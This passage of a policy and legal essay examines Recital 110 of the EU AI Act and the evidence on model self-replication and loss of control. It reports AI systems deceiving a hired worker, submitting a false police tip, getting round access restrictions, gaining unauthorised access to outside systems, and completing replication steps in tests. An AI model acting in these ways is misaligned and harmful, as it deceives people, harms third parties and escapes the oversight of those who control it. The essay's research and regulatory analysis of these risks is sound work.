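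The heading of the leaked draft refers to changes from "Commission compromise proposal v2", which suggests that the negotiators were working on a text the Commission had written. Taylor Wessing also reported in late November that the Commission's compromise had become the basis for the talks. The draft marks another recital, on the summary of training data, as "proposed by EP" (the European Parliament), but the paragraph on systemic risk has no such label.

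The Commission is therefore the most likely author, though this is far from certain. It takes part in the G7's work on the EU's behalf, and its officials would have had the code at hand. But the drafters may have labelled Parliament's proposals inconsistently, and Parliament had reasons to want such a paragraph, since it had asked in June for developers to understand and control their models. The Spanish presidency had signed the Bletchley Declaration and put "international approaches" into its own draft of 28 November. Outside groups were also sending negotiators paragraphs ready for insertion. All the source documents were public, so any of these parties could have copied from them.

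The reasons are even less clear. Kutterer thinks time pressure, the fierce debate about existential risk and the example of the Digital Services Act probably all contributed to the way the deal links capabilities to risks, but she is writing about the scheme as a whole, not particular items in the list.

The drafters' use of their sources suggests that they gave more thought to the phrase on control and alignment than to self-replication. Self-replication was one line in a G7 list that they adopted in full and in the same order, so they may have included it without any special interest in it. The phrase on control and alignment was not in that list. Somebody took it from a different document and put it first, which must have been deliberate. But this person may have mainly wanted the words on "intentional misuse" and copied the rest of the phrase along with them.

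### Whether prior endorsement made the wording easy to accept

France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7, and all three signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. The three governments would have found it awkward to object in December to wording they had endorsed five weeks earlier. In their November non-paper, they had even proposed the Hiroshima principles as a basis for codes of conduct. On 1 December, the day the ambassadors discussed the rules for models, the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider policy framework that included the code.

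The later history of the text is consistent with this explanation. The eight items went through two rounds of editing without changing in substance, and the reported objections concerned duties rather than the description of the risks. According to Open Future, the last French objections on models were about copyright and the compute threshold. Agence Europe reports that France, Germany and other governments argued in January for looser requirements on the most powerful systems, to protect their national champions.

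Officials could still rewrite recitals in January, as they did with the one on training data. In December, that recital said only that the summary should be comprehensive and not too technical. By 26 January, it also referred to trade secrets and the rights of copyright holders, on which governments and industry had lobbied hard. If a government had felt as strongly about self-replication, it could have tried to have the phrase removed or softened.

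But their earlier endorsement did not lead the three governments to agree to much else. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that around 1 December, a month after Bletchley, they still did not support the presidency's approach to foundation models. They evidently saw no contradiction between recognising the risks in an international statement and opposing binding rules about them at home. The statements allowed for this, since the Bletchley signatories had agreed that countries might classify risks differently according to their circumstances and laws, and the G7 had written that jurisdictions could take "their own unique approaches".

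Prior endorsement also cannot fully explain the other governments' apparent acceptance of the list. Only six member states signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own name: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21 were party to it only through the EU, yet there is no sign that any of them objected to the list.

A simpler explanation for why all 27 governments accepted the list of risks is that a recital imposes no duties, and they had little time and much larger disagreements over the threshold, copyright and police use of facial recognition. They might have accepted a list in original wording just as readily. The borrowed wording probably helped, since it gave the drafters a ready-made text and potential critics less to argue about, but no negotiator's account confirms that the governments accepted the list because of it.

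## Experiments and incidents: the evidence on self-replication and control

When the drafters copied the phrase on self-replication into the recital in late 2023, no published test had shown a model replicating itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 had failed the best-known test. Models have since become much better at the separate steps of self-replication, and in October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that some models could complete all the steps in sequence in simplified tests.

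In nearly all of this research, people told the model what to do, so it provides evidence of ability but little evidence of whether a model would copy itself unasked. The evidence on the recital's other concern, control and alignment, comes partly from incidents in which models did things nobody had asked for.

### The test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became the organisation METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, describes how the team tested whether GPT-4 could earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The team connected the model to a program that carried out its commands on a rented server, and gave it a little money and an account for using a language model over the internet.

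In this test, a copy could have been a second program that used GPT-4 through the account, without needing the model's weights. OpenAI could have stopped every such copy by closing the account, so this was a weak form of self-replication.

The team's tasks included making plans, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. In one example, GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The example became famous, but GPT-4 deceived the worker while pursuing a task its testers had set. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had picked the examples in the report to illustrate particular dangers.

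ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating on its own, and OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of it. The result was preliminary because ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and had not tested the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both. When companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for self-replication, the main test so far had not shown this ability.

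### Four agents and twelve tasks

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's work in more detail. The METR version dates from December 2023, the month of the final trilogue. The edition under ARC's name is probably earlier, so the recital's drafters may have been able to read it.

The researchers wanted to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation". They defined this as the ability to do all of the following without help:

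- make money;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition does not require a model to steal its own weights from its developer, so that the measure would still be useful if somebody else had leaked or stolen them. It is much more demanding than the recital's phrase "making copies of themselves", which covers only part of the definition's third item.

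The researchers built four agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that carried out its commands. Three used GPT-4 and one used Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, and nine of the 48 runs were completed. All four agents found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included the task most like replication, installing a small open-source model on a rented server.

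Many runs ended with an agent repeating the same failed command or inventing a result. One agent had to make sure its own program would always restart after a failure. It issued a command that would have shut the program down if the real program had been running on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of autonomous replication. The failures are good evidence for this, because the researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world. But they warned that the results could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models. The released version of GPT-4 completed four tasks, while a pre-release version with the same supporting program completed one. OpenAI had trained the released version further to be helpful and harmless, so training with ordinary commercial aims may also make a model better at replicating.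 However, the comparison is based on only one run per task.

The models sometimes refused to take part. In the run that involved writing a phishing email to trick a volunteer into revealing a password, the agent refused ten times, in about 6 per cent of its actions. The researchers replaced each refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, because they were testing the models' ability. This was sensible for their purpose, since a criminal could train a model not to refuse, but it means the study cannot show what these models would have done if their refusals had been left in place.

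### RepliBench and the separate steps

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published RepliBench, a larger set of tests with 20 tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of them, which cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing resources, copying the model onto them, and keeping it running there.

The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. AISI normally repeats each task ten times for each model, so these figures are less vulnerable to a lucky run than the 2023 results. The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto that computing power and keep their access.

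A model that succeeds on 60 per cent of separate tasks may have a lower chance of replicating, because replication requires it to complete every stage. If it has a 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four stages, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. Being able to retry after a failure would raise that chance. If one stage is much harder than the others, as AISI found, the result depends mostly on that stage.

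A real attempt would also have to go unnoticed. UK AISI judged current models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and stressed that its tasks were simpler than the real actions. The scores could also be too low if a model deliberately did badly. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of this and found none, but acknowledged that its monitor could have missed some.

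UK AISI defines self-replication as a model creating copies of itself "without being explicitly prompted to do so". RepliBench doesn't measure this, because it prompts models to perform the actions it tests. The institute reported that there was not yet any evidence of spontaneous attempts.

### The Fudan claims

While AISI was measuring separate steps of self-replication, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems built on two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They reported that both systems could replicate themselves, and could use this ability to avoid being shut down and to create a chain of copies.

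A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), explains why its conclusion differed from those of other evaluators. They had tested parts of the process separately and reported that models lacked the planning, creativity and persistence for some of them. The Fudan researchers tested self-replication as a single end-to-end task, which they argued required the same abilities as the separate ones.

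Testing the whole task can reveal what tests of individual steps miss. A model might fail a step because the test requires a particular method, but find another way when only the final result counts. It might also pass every step separately but fail to combine them. If the model produces a working copy of itself, that is direct evidence that it can do so under the test conditions.

The disagreement is mostly about how much those conditions leave out. Anyone can download the weights of Llama and Qwen, so a system built on them does not have to get past a developer's security to obtain them. Copying a model onto an available computer also does not show that the system could pay for computers, or keep a copy running while someone tried to remove it. METR's definition and RepliBench both include obtaining resources. The Fudan finding that these models replicated and AISI's later judgement that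 models would probably fail in the real world can therefore both be right.

Pan and colleagues went much further, warning that AI systems could take over more devices, "form an AI species" and collude against people. An experiment in which a system carries out a replication task cannot establish this prediction about motives and conflict. Their claim about shutdown also concerns what the systems could do. As evidence of ability, though, the Fudan work undermines the idea that only the largest models could be a problem, since both models were weaker than the leading ones of the time.

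### Smaller models and cheaper machines in 2026

An October 2026 Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from beginning to end in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

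Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their past rate. They thought small models might soon afterwards be able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, with no central machine to switch off. The number of copies might take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month if there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody removed any copies.

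Critics soon objected that the study did not show self-replication because the researchers had simplified the experiments and run the controlling model elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

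The objection about the controlling model is more serious for the wording of Recital 110. If a large model on one machine installs a small model on another, the large model has not copied itself. And unless the small model can install the next copy without help, the process ends when somebody switches off the large one. Removing security steps is easier to defend, because it lets researchers test whether a model can do the rest of the work. But it makes the result a poor guide to how often an attempt would succeed against protected devices.

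The forecast is also less certain than the test results, because it assumes that progress on the separate steps will carry over to combining them, which is where the small models failed.

A model that can copy itself may be too small for its training compute alone to place it in the Act's systemic-risk tier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion fragments would therefore need about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the tier's compute threshold.

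Recital 110 also mentions models "training other models", which the replication tests mostly do not cover. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied this alongside direct copying. In one set-up, a small model generated the training text for a new one. In another, it copied its own weights with random changes. Small models could in principle reproduce and evolve in these ways, and selection improved them. Hintze also found that selection reduced the rate of random change, and that a language model could lower its own rate to zero, which might stop it evolving further.

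Reproducing by training a new model remained technically and economically infeasible for a large model, though Hintze found that leading models could write small replicators that reproduce this way. Copying existing weights is far cheaper, so it is the more immediate concern of the two risks the recital lists together.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, three days before the replication study appeared, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of action that Claude took without being asked, none of which was self-replication. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach protected data, and avoided limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American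 federal, state or local agencies.

In the best-documented case, an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates it to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a tip form for the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

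Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude's instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the police to receive invented evidence, and a sensible person with the same instructions would not have sent it, although one could blame the people who wrote the instructions for the omission. The incident is a small example of the gap between instructions and intentions that the recital's phrase on alignment describes.

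The cases in which Claude got round a limit somebody had set are closer to the worry about control. Anthropic could still stop its models. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. But detection was the weak point, and an operator's power to stop a model is of little use until someone notices that something has gone wrong. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

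Anthropic, assessing its own product, described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Outsiders will find this harder to check because the company withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### How often such things happen

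The October report shows that unintended actions occur, but not how often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for more serious cases. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

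Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. That search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and the company later found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

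Dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring but nearly meaningless rate, because the search deliberately covered many records that were unlikely to contain such an incident. The company also used Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models. The wide search makes it less likely that many serious incidents went unnoticed, but the earlier search failed, which is a reason for caution.

AISI's test of another model, Claude Mythos 5, gives a more useful figure. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The figure shows that such behaviour can be common in a particular setting, but it does not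 apply to ordinary use because the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

The replication tests have known numbers of attempts and clear criteria for success, and other researchers could repeat them. But in these tests, researchers tell the model to do what people are worried about. The incidents are better evidence on alignment because the model took the harmful step without being told to, though the companies that find them decide what to search for and what to publish. To learn whether a model would replicate unasked, researchers would have to give it an unrelated task and the means to copy itself, then count how often it did.

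## Legal analysis: what the recital can and cannot require

A recital imposes no duty by itself, so any obligation to test for self-replication or prevent it must come from the Act's articles. The main one is Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The articles define that term fairly loosely, so a judge or official can use Recital 110 to decide which dangers the term covers.

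### The force of a recital

Under the EU's *Joint Practical Guide*, a drafting manual for officials, recitals give concise reasons for a law's main provisions. They "shall not contain normative provisions or political exhortations" and should be impossible to confuse with the articles. Recital 110 mostly follows this advice. It mentions a "need to pay attention" to certain risks without saying who must do so. Under the manual, the reasons for a general law also need not assess the facts behind it. The legislators could therefore list self-replication even though they could not have shown in 2023 that any model was capable of it.

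The Court of Justice, which has the last word on the meaning of EU law, set the limits of recitals in a series of farming cases. One of these, *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), concerned subsidies for storing beef. A general regulation required traders to store the meat within six days of slaughter, and several temporary schemes had extended this to ten. A later scheme had no article on the time limit, but the German version contained a recital saying that adapting the time limit was appropriate. The Court held that the limit was still six days, because a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a rule but cannot itself be a rule.

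*Nilsson & Ors* (1998), another European Court of Justice case, arose from Sweden's prosecution of three people over the use of semen from Belgian Blue cattle, a heavily muscled breed that often needs Caesarean sections to calve. A directive barred member states from prohibiting semen from bulls that another state had tested and accepted, though one of its recitals said that breeding must avoid "any impairment of the pedigree". The Court ruled that this recital did not allow Sweden to impose a ban that the directive's articles excluded.

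In the third case, *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), German customs had reclaimed an export subsidy on cheese because the cheese was meant for processing and a recital described the subsidy as calculated for cheese eaten directly. The European Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a preamble to interpret articles "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording", so the cheese could qualify if it fell under one of the listed product codes.

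Under these rulings, Recital 110 can still help interpret an article whose wording is unclear. In the beef case, the Court could not settle the meaning of "quantity placed in store" from the words alone, so it looked at the aims of the scheme and decided that only meat eligible for the subsidy counted. "Systemic risk" is a much broader term, and Recital 110 is the Act's most detailed account of the dangers behind it.

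### The definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk that a chatbot miscalculates a bill would not qualify, because weak models make the same mistake. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition next to the duties that depend on it.

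Self-replication is a harder case. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence, and in Zhou and Freeman's tests a fairly small model could install a language model on most types of hardware. If weak models learn to replicate reliably, a provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the strongest ones. The best reply is probably that a strong model poses a different risk because it could get past defences that would stop a weak one.

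The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society as a whole. Grammatically, reach and harm are both ways of affecting the market, so harm to public safety is not enough on its own. In practice, most harm on the scale the legislators had in mind would affect the market too. A model that disabled a major port, for example, would endanger people and interrupt trade. "Reasonably foreseeable" harm need not have happened yet, which matters for risks known mainly from experiments.

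Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of companies between a model's developer and the final user. Problems of control and alignment fit this well. If a developer supplies thousands of firms with a model that sometimes ignores instructions, all their products may inherit the fault. Self-replication fits less well, because a model that copies itself onto other people's servers spreads without passing through any customer. A court could still read the phrase broadly enough to include this. Recital 110 would support that reading, since the legislators are unlikely to have listed self-replication if the definition always excluded it.

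### Which models fall in the tier

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP. Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Neither way requires anyone to show that the model could cause one of the harms in Recital 110.

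When the Commission designates a model, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. *Recital 111*, in the same firm's copy, mentions others, including the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it can use. Autonomy and tools are the most relevant to self-replication, because a model needs both to copy itself unaided.

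The Commission must still find that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. A small model that was good only at copying itself would probably fall short on capabilities, so the Commission would have to rely on its impact. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, finds it unclear whether the Commission must use all the criteria and how it should weigh them. The annex largely answers the first question, since the Commission "shall take into account the following criteria", but it gives no weights.

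Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider that notifies the Commission can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this argument has to be based on the model's capabilities. A promise to sell the model only to careful customers would therefore presumably not be enough. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. A provider making this argument has to address some set of risks, and those in Recital 110 are the obvious ones to start with.

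### The duties in Article 55

A provider of a model with systemic risk has four additional duties:

- **Evaluation.** It must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing.
- **Risk reduction.** It must assess and reduce "possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
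- **Incidents.** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- **Security.** It must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cybersecurity threats.

Article 55 does not mention self-replication, alignment or control. Recital 110 can influence how the duties on evaluation and risk reduction are read, because both duties refer to systemic risks. It adds little to the duties on incidents and security.

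The European Commission's *Recital 114* states that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and continue to assess its risks afterwards. Providers can test internally or use independent outsiders, "as appropriate". In some cases, a developer could therefore meet the evaluation duty with its own staff, much as it could have under Parliament's 2023 text.

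### A model that copies itself before release

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, and plans to sell it in the EU. In a test before release, engineers ask the model to repair some software. It does, but it also copies itself to a second server without being asked.

The duty to notify would normally arise long before this test. The company has two weeks from when it reaches the threshold or knows that it will. The legislators observed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* that developers can know this before training ends, because they reserve computing power well in advance. At a total of 4 × 10^18 operations a second, the training would take about 58 days and pass 10^25 FLOP after about 29. Even a company that had not foreseen this would have to notify the Commission by day 43. One that had planned the whole run in advance might have to do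 so before training began.

Article 52 lets a company argue against classification when it notifies the Commission, so the company may have said that its model poses no systemic risk several weeks before the model copies itself.

The company's best defence is that the duties in Article 55 do not apply yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also excludes such activities from the Act's scope. Read literally, these provisions would leave the test outside the Act.

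Articles 52 and 55 suggest that some duties can arise before a model is released. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", and Article 52 requires notice of models that are still in training. Neither provision would have much effect if duties began only at release. Recital 110 gives some further support, since it describes systemic risks as able to arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model".

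One way to reconcile these provisions is to apply the duties throughout the development of any model meant for sale. Another is to apply them only from release, but to require the company to have assessed by then what happened during development. The second reading fits the wording of the exclusion better. Under both readings, the company would have to deal with the test result before it could lawfully release the model in the EU. If it abandoned the model, the second reading would leave it with no duty to assess the incident.

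Keeping the finished model for its own staff would not necessarily exempt the company from the duties either. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission bases this on Recital 97, so a company could object that a recital cannot extend the law's scope.

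The table assumes that the company still intends to release the model.

| Duty | What the company must do | Does Recital 110 change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Notify within two weeks of knowing that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP | No, because the duty depends on capabilities, which the law presumes from compute |
| Evaluate the model | Document the adversarial testing and investigate the copying before release | Somewhat, because it makes self-replication hard to leave out |
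| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Find out how and why the model copied itself, and reduce the chance of a repetition, by release at the latest | Yes, because it supports treating the copying as a sign of a possible systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents | Report only if the copying led to serious harm | No |
| Secure the model | Find the copy, then delete or protect it | No |

Whether there is a serious incident to report depends largely on who owns the second server and what happens to it. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company has no serious incident to report if the server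 is its own and the copy did nothing, even if its engineers find the result worrying. It probably does have one if the server belongs to a hospital and a patient is seriously harmed because it stopped working.

The security duty in Article 55 applies even without such harm. It is not limited to outside attacks, and a copy on a poorly protected server is easy to steal no matter who put it there.

Without Recital 110, the company would still have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and secure it, but it could more easily argue that one unrequested copy on one server is unrelated to systemic risk. The recital does not establish how serious the risk is or which safeguards are sufficient.

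If the company had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the legal presumption of high-impact capabilities would not apply to the model. Even if the model behaved the same way, Article 55 would apply only if it had such capabilities anyway or the Commission designated it. The recital could not bring the model into the systemic-risk tier, for the same reason that a recital could not give beef traders another four days.

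### Whether loss of control is a systemic risk

The European Commission gives "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models as an example of a systemic risk, citing Recital 110. Its view does not bind the Court of Justice, but companies have good reason to follow it because the Commission enforces these rules.

The recital's wording offers some support for reading its eight specific concerns as examples of systemic risks, in a list that is open to additions. In the European Commission's version, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the broad harms in the first sentence, and the list of specific concerns starts with "In particular". The leaked draft of December 2023 also supports this reading, since it had the heading "Clarifying recital – systemic risk", but a court would probably not give much weight to a leaked draft.

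The narrower reading relies on a difference between the recital's first and third sentences. In the first, the legislators state what systemic risks include, while in the third they report that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention" to certain risks, which attributes the judgement to others. The G7 governments and the Bletchley signatories wrote before the EU definition was final, so they were not interpreting it. A risk can also deserve attention without having a significant impact on the Union market, and the cheese case rules out using a recital to remove the requirement of such an impact.

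Loss of control can meet the definition of systemic risk, although this reading is right that no item on the list does so automatically. A model that copied itself around one university's closed network, for example, would have no noticeable effect on the EU market. But the law covers foreseeable effects, and if a developer could no longer stop a model that businesses across the EU relied on, serious effects on safety and the market would be easy to foresee.

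The dispute also matters less at the assessment stage, because Article 55 requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks. A provider cannot know that loss of control falls outside the definition until it has examined how its model might escape control and what would follow. The dispute matters more when the AI Office wants an expensive safeguard and the provider replies that the danger is too remote or too small to qualify as a systemic risk.

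### Criticism of the concept

Carey argues that the Act makes uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. He thinks the Act's term "systemic risk" mostly stands in for not knowing what these models will do. In finance, where the term has a longer history, it means that one failure brings down others through the links between institutions, as happened in 2008. The Act also uses it for harm from a model's interaction with society, such as damage to democracy, which is harder to measure and has fewer precedents.

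Carey finds the same problem in the classification tests, since the standard for high-impact capabilities is defined by comparison with existing models. The compute threshold is precise, but he objects that a model below it could be dangerous in critical infrastructure while one above it might be harmless. He concludes that the thresholds do not specify what the systemic risk is or which risks the law is meant to prevent.

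The last point is fair for the thresholds but too strong for the Act as a whole, because Recital 110 lists dangers the legislators had in mind. However, the recital gives examples more than it sets limits. A developer can learn from it that self-replication is a relevant concern, but not how reliably or under what conditions a model must replicate before the risk becomes systemic.

A defender of the Act can reply that a flexible term can adapt as the technology changes. Teichmann, writing about the law's risk tiers in general in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, expects standards bodies and regulators to work out measures and acceptable levels of risk over time. Carey accepts that the Commission has the power to update the thresholds so that they can keep up with the technology. One of his own examples also supports the case for flexibility. The EU once regulated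 the mesh size of fishing nets to spare small fish, and scientists later questioned whether catching the large ones was any better for the stock. A precise rule on self-replication from 2023 could have aged just as badly, since the best-known test at the time had found GPT-4 incapable of it.

As Carey notes, the Commission cannot use delegated acts to change essential elements of a law. It can adjust the compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII, but it probably could not rewrite the definition of systemic risk. If the words "across the value chain" excluded a model that spreads by itself, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover it.

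Carey's other objections concern who has to deal with the risk. Providers do much of the work of identifying and reducing systemic risks, and they help write the code of practice for doing so. They have the expertise, but he worries that they will concentrate on risks they can measure. Self-replication is likely to get attention because testers can check whether a copy is running. Whether a model follows human intent is much harder to measure, so the recital's phrase on alignment could get less attention.

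Carey also criticises the Act for separating models from the systems that companies build with them. The duties in Article 55 apply to the model's provider, while a company that builds a product on the model may have only transparency duties unless the product is high-risk. This matters for self-replication, which depends on the access a system gives the model. A software firm that let a model install programs on its customers' servers would create the conditions for the model to copy itself, but Article 55 would not require the firm to assess that risk. Carey acknowledges that extending the duties to such firms could overburden small companies and make the risks harder to manage consistently.

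## Implementation records: the code of practice and enforcement

The final code of practice, from July 2025, turned the wording of Recital 110 into "loss of control", one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The code includes self-replication and misalignment as possible causes. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's underlying duties. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

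The experts who wrote the code published their drafts and explained many of their changes, so its history is much easier to follow than the trilogues'. Enforcement is harder to follow because most of the evidence comes from press reports and officials' remarks about cases that are still open.

### Sorting the recital's list

Under Recital 116 of the Act, the code should contribute to a "risk taxonomy" that classifies systemic risks by type, nature and source. Recital 110 was a poor starting point because its list mixes harms, such as loss of privacy, with things a model can do, such as copying itself, and ways harm spreads, such as a chain reaction.

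The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in October 2024 and involved hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society. Matthias Samwald led the working group on identifying risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control, led the group on technical safeguards.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, November 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. It described loss of control only as "issues related to the inability to control" powerful autonomous models, which adds little to the name.

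They listed the sources of these risks separately, as capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and circumstances such as its access to tools. The table shows what became of the eight items in Recital 110.

| Item in Recital 110 | Place in the first draft |
|---|---|
| Control and alignment | Loss of control is a systemic risk, and misalignment is a dangerous propensity |
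| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | A systemic risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | A systemic risk |
| Control of physical systems and critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure is among the further risks that signatories may consider |
| Self-replication and training other models | A dangerous capability |
| Bias and discrimination | Large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, and bias is a dangerous propensity |
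| Disinformation and privacy | Disinformation is part of manipulation, and privacy is among the further risks |
| Chain reaction | One of several ways in which a risk can develop |

Self-replication thus became a capability that can lead to a risk, rather than a risk in itself. This makes sense because a model that copies itself to a test server at an engineer's request harms nobody. The split between capabilities and propensities also fits the experimental evidence, since the replication tests mostly measure capability.

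Of the six risks, only automated AI research had no clear counterpart in the recital, although "training other models" comes close. The experts also restored the comma that the G7 and the EU's drafters had left out of the item on weapons.

### From six risks to four

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, December 2024) divided the risks into two levels. Signatories would have to treat five risks as systemic. Four came from the November list, and the fifth, "loss of human oversight", combined loss of control with automated AI research. The second level included major accidents, surveillance and the spread of child sexual abuse material, which signatories would only have to consider when looking for additional risks.

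The new, more informative description of loss of human oversight covered threats to public safety from AI that people cannot oversee or control, and gave evading oversight and deceiving people as examples. Self-replication and misalignment "with human intent and values" were still listed as sources of risk. In November the experts had only called such sources "particularly relevant", but signatories now had to consider them when analysing each systemic risk.

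The experts also stated that capabilities are not risks in themselves and that many have beneficial uses. The trilogue negotiators had cut a similar point about defensive uses from the G7's item on cyber capabilities, so the experts restored it in a more general form.

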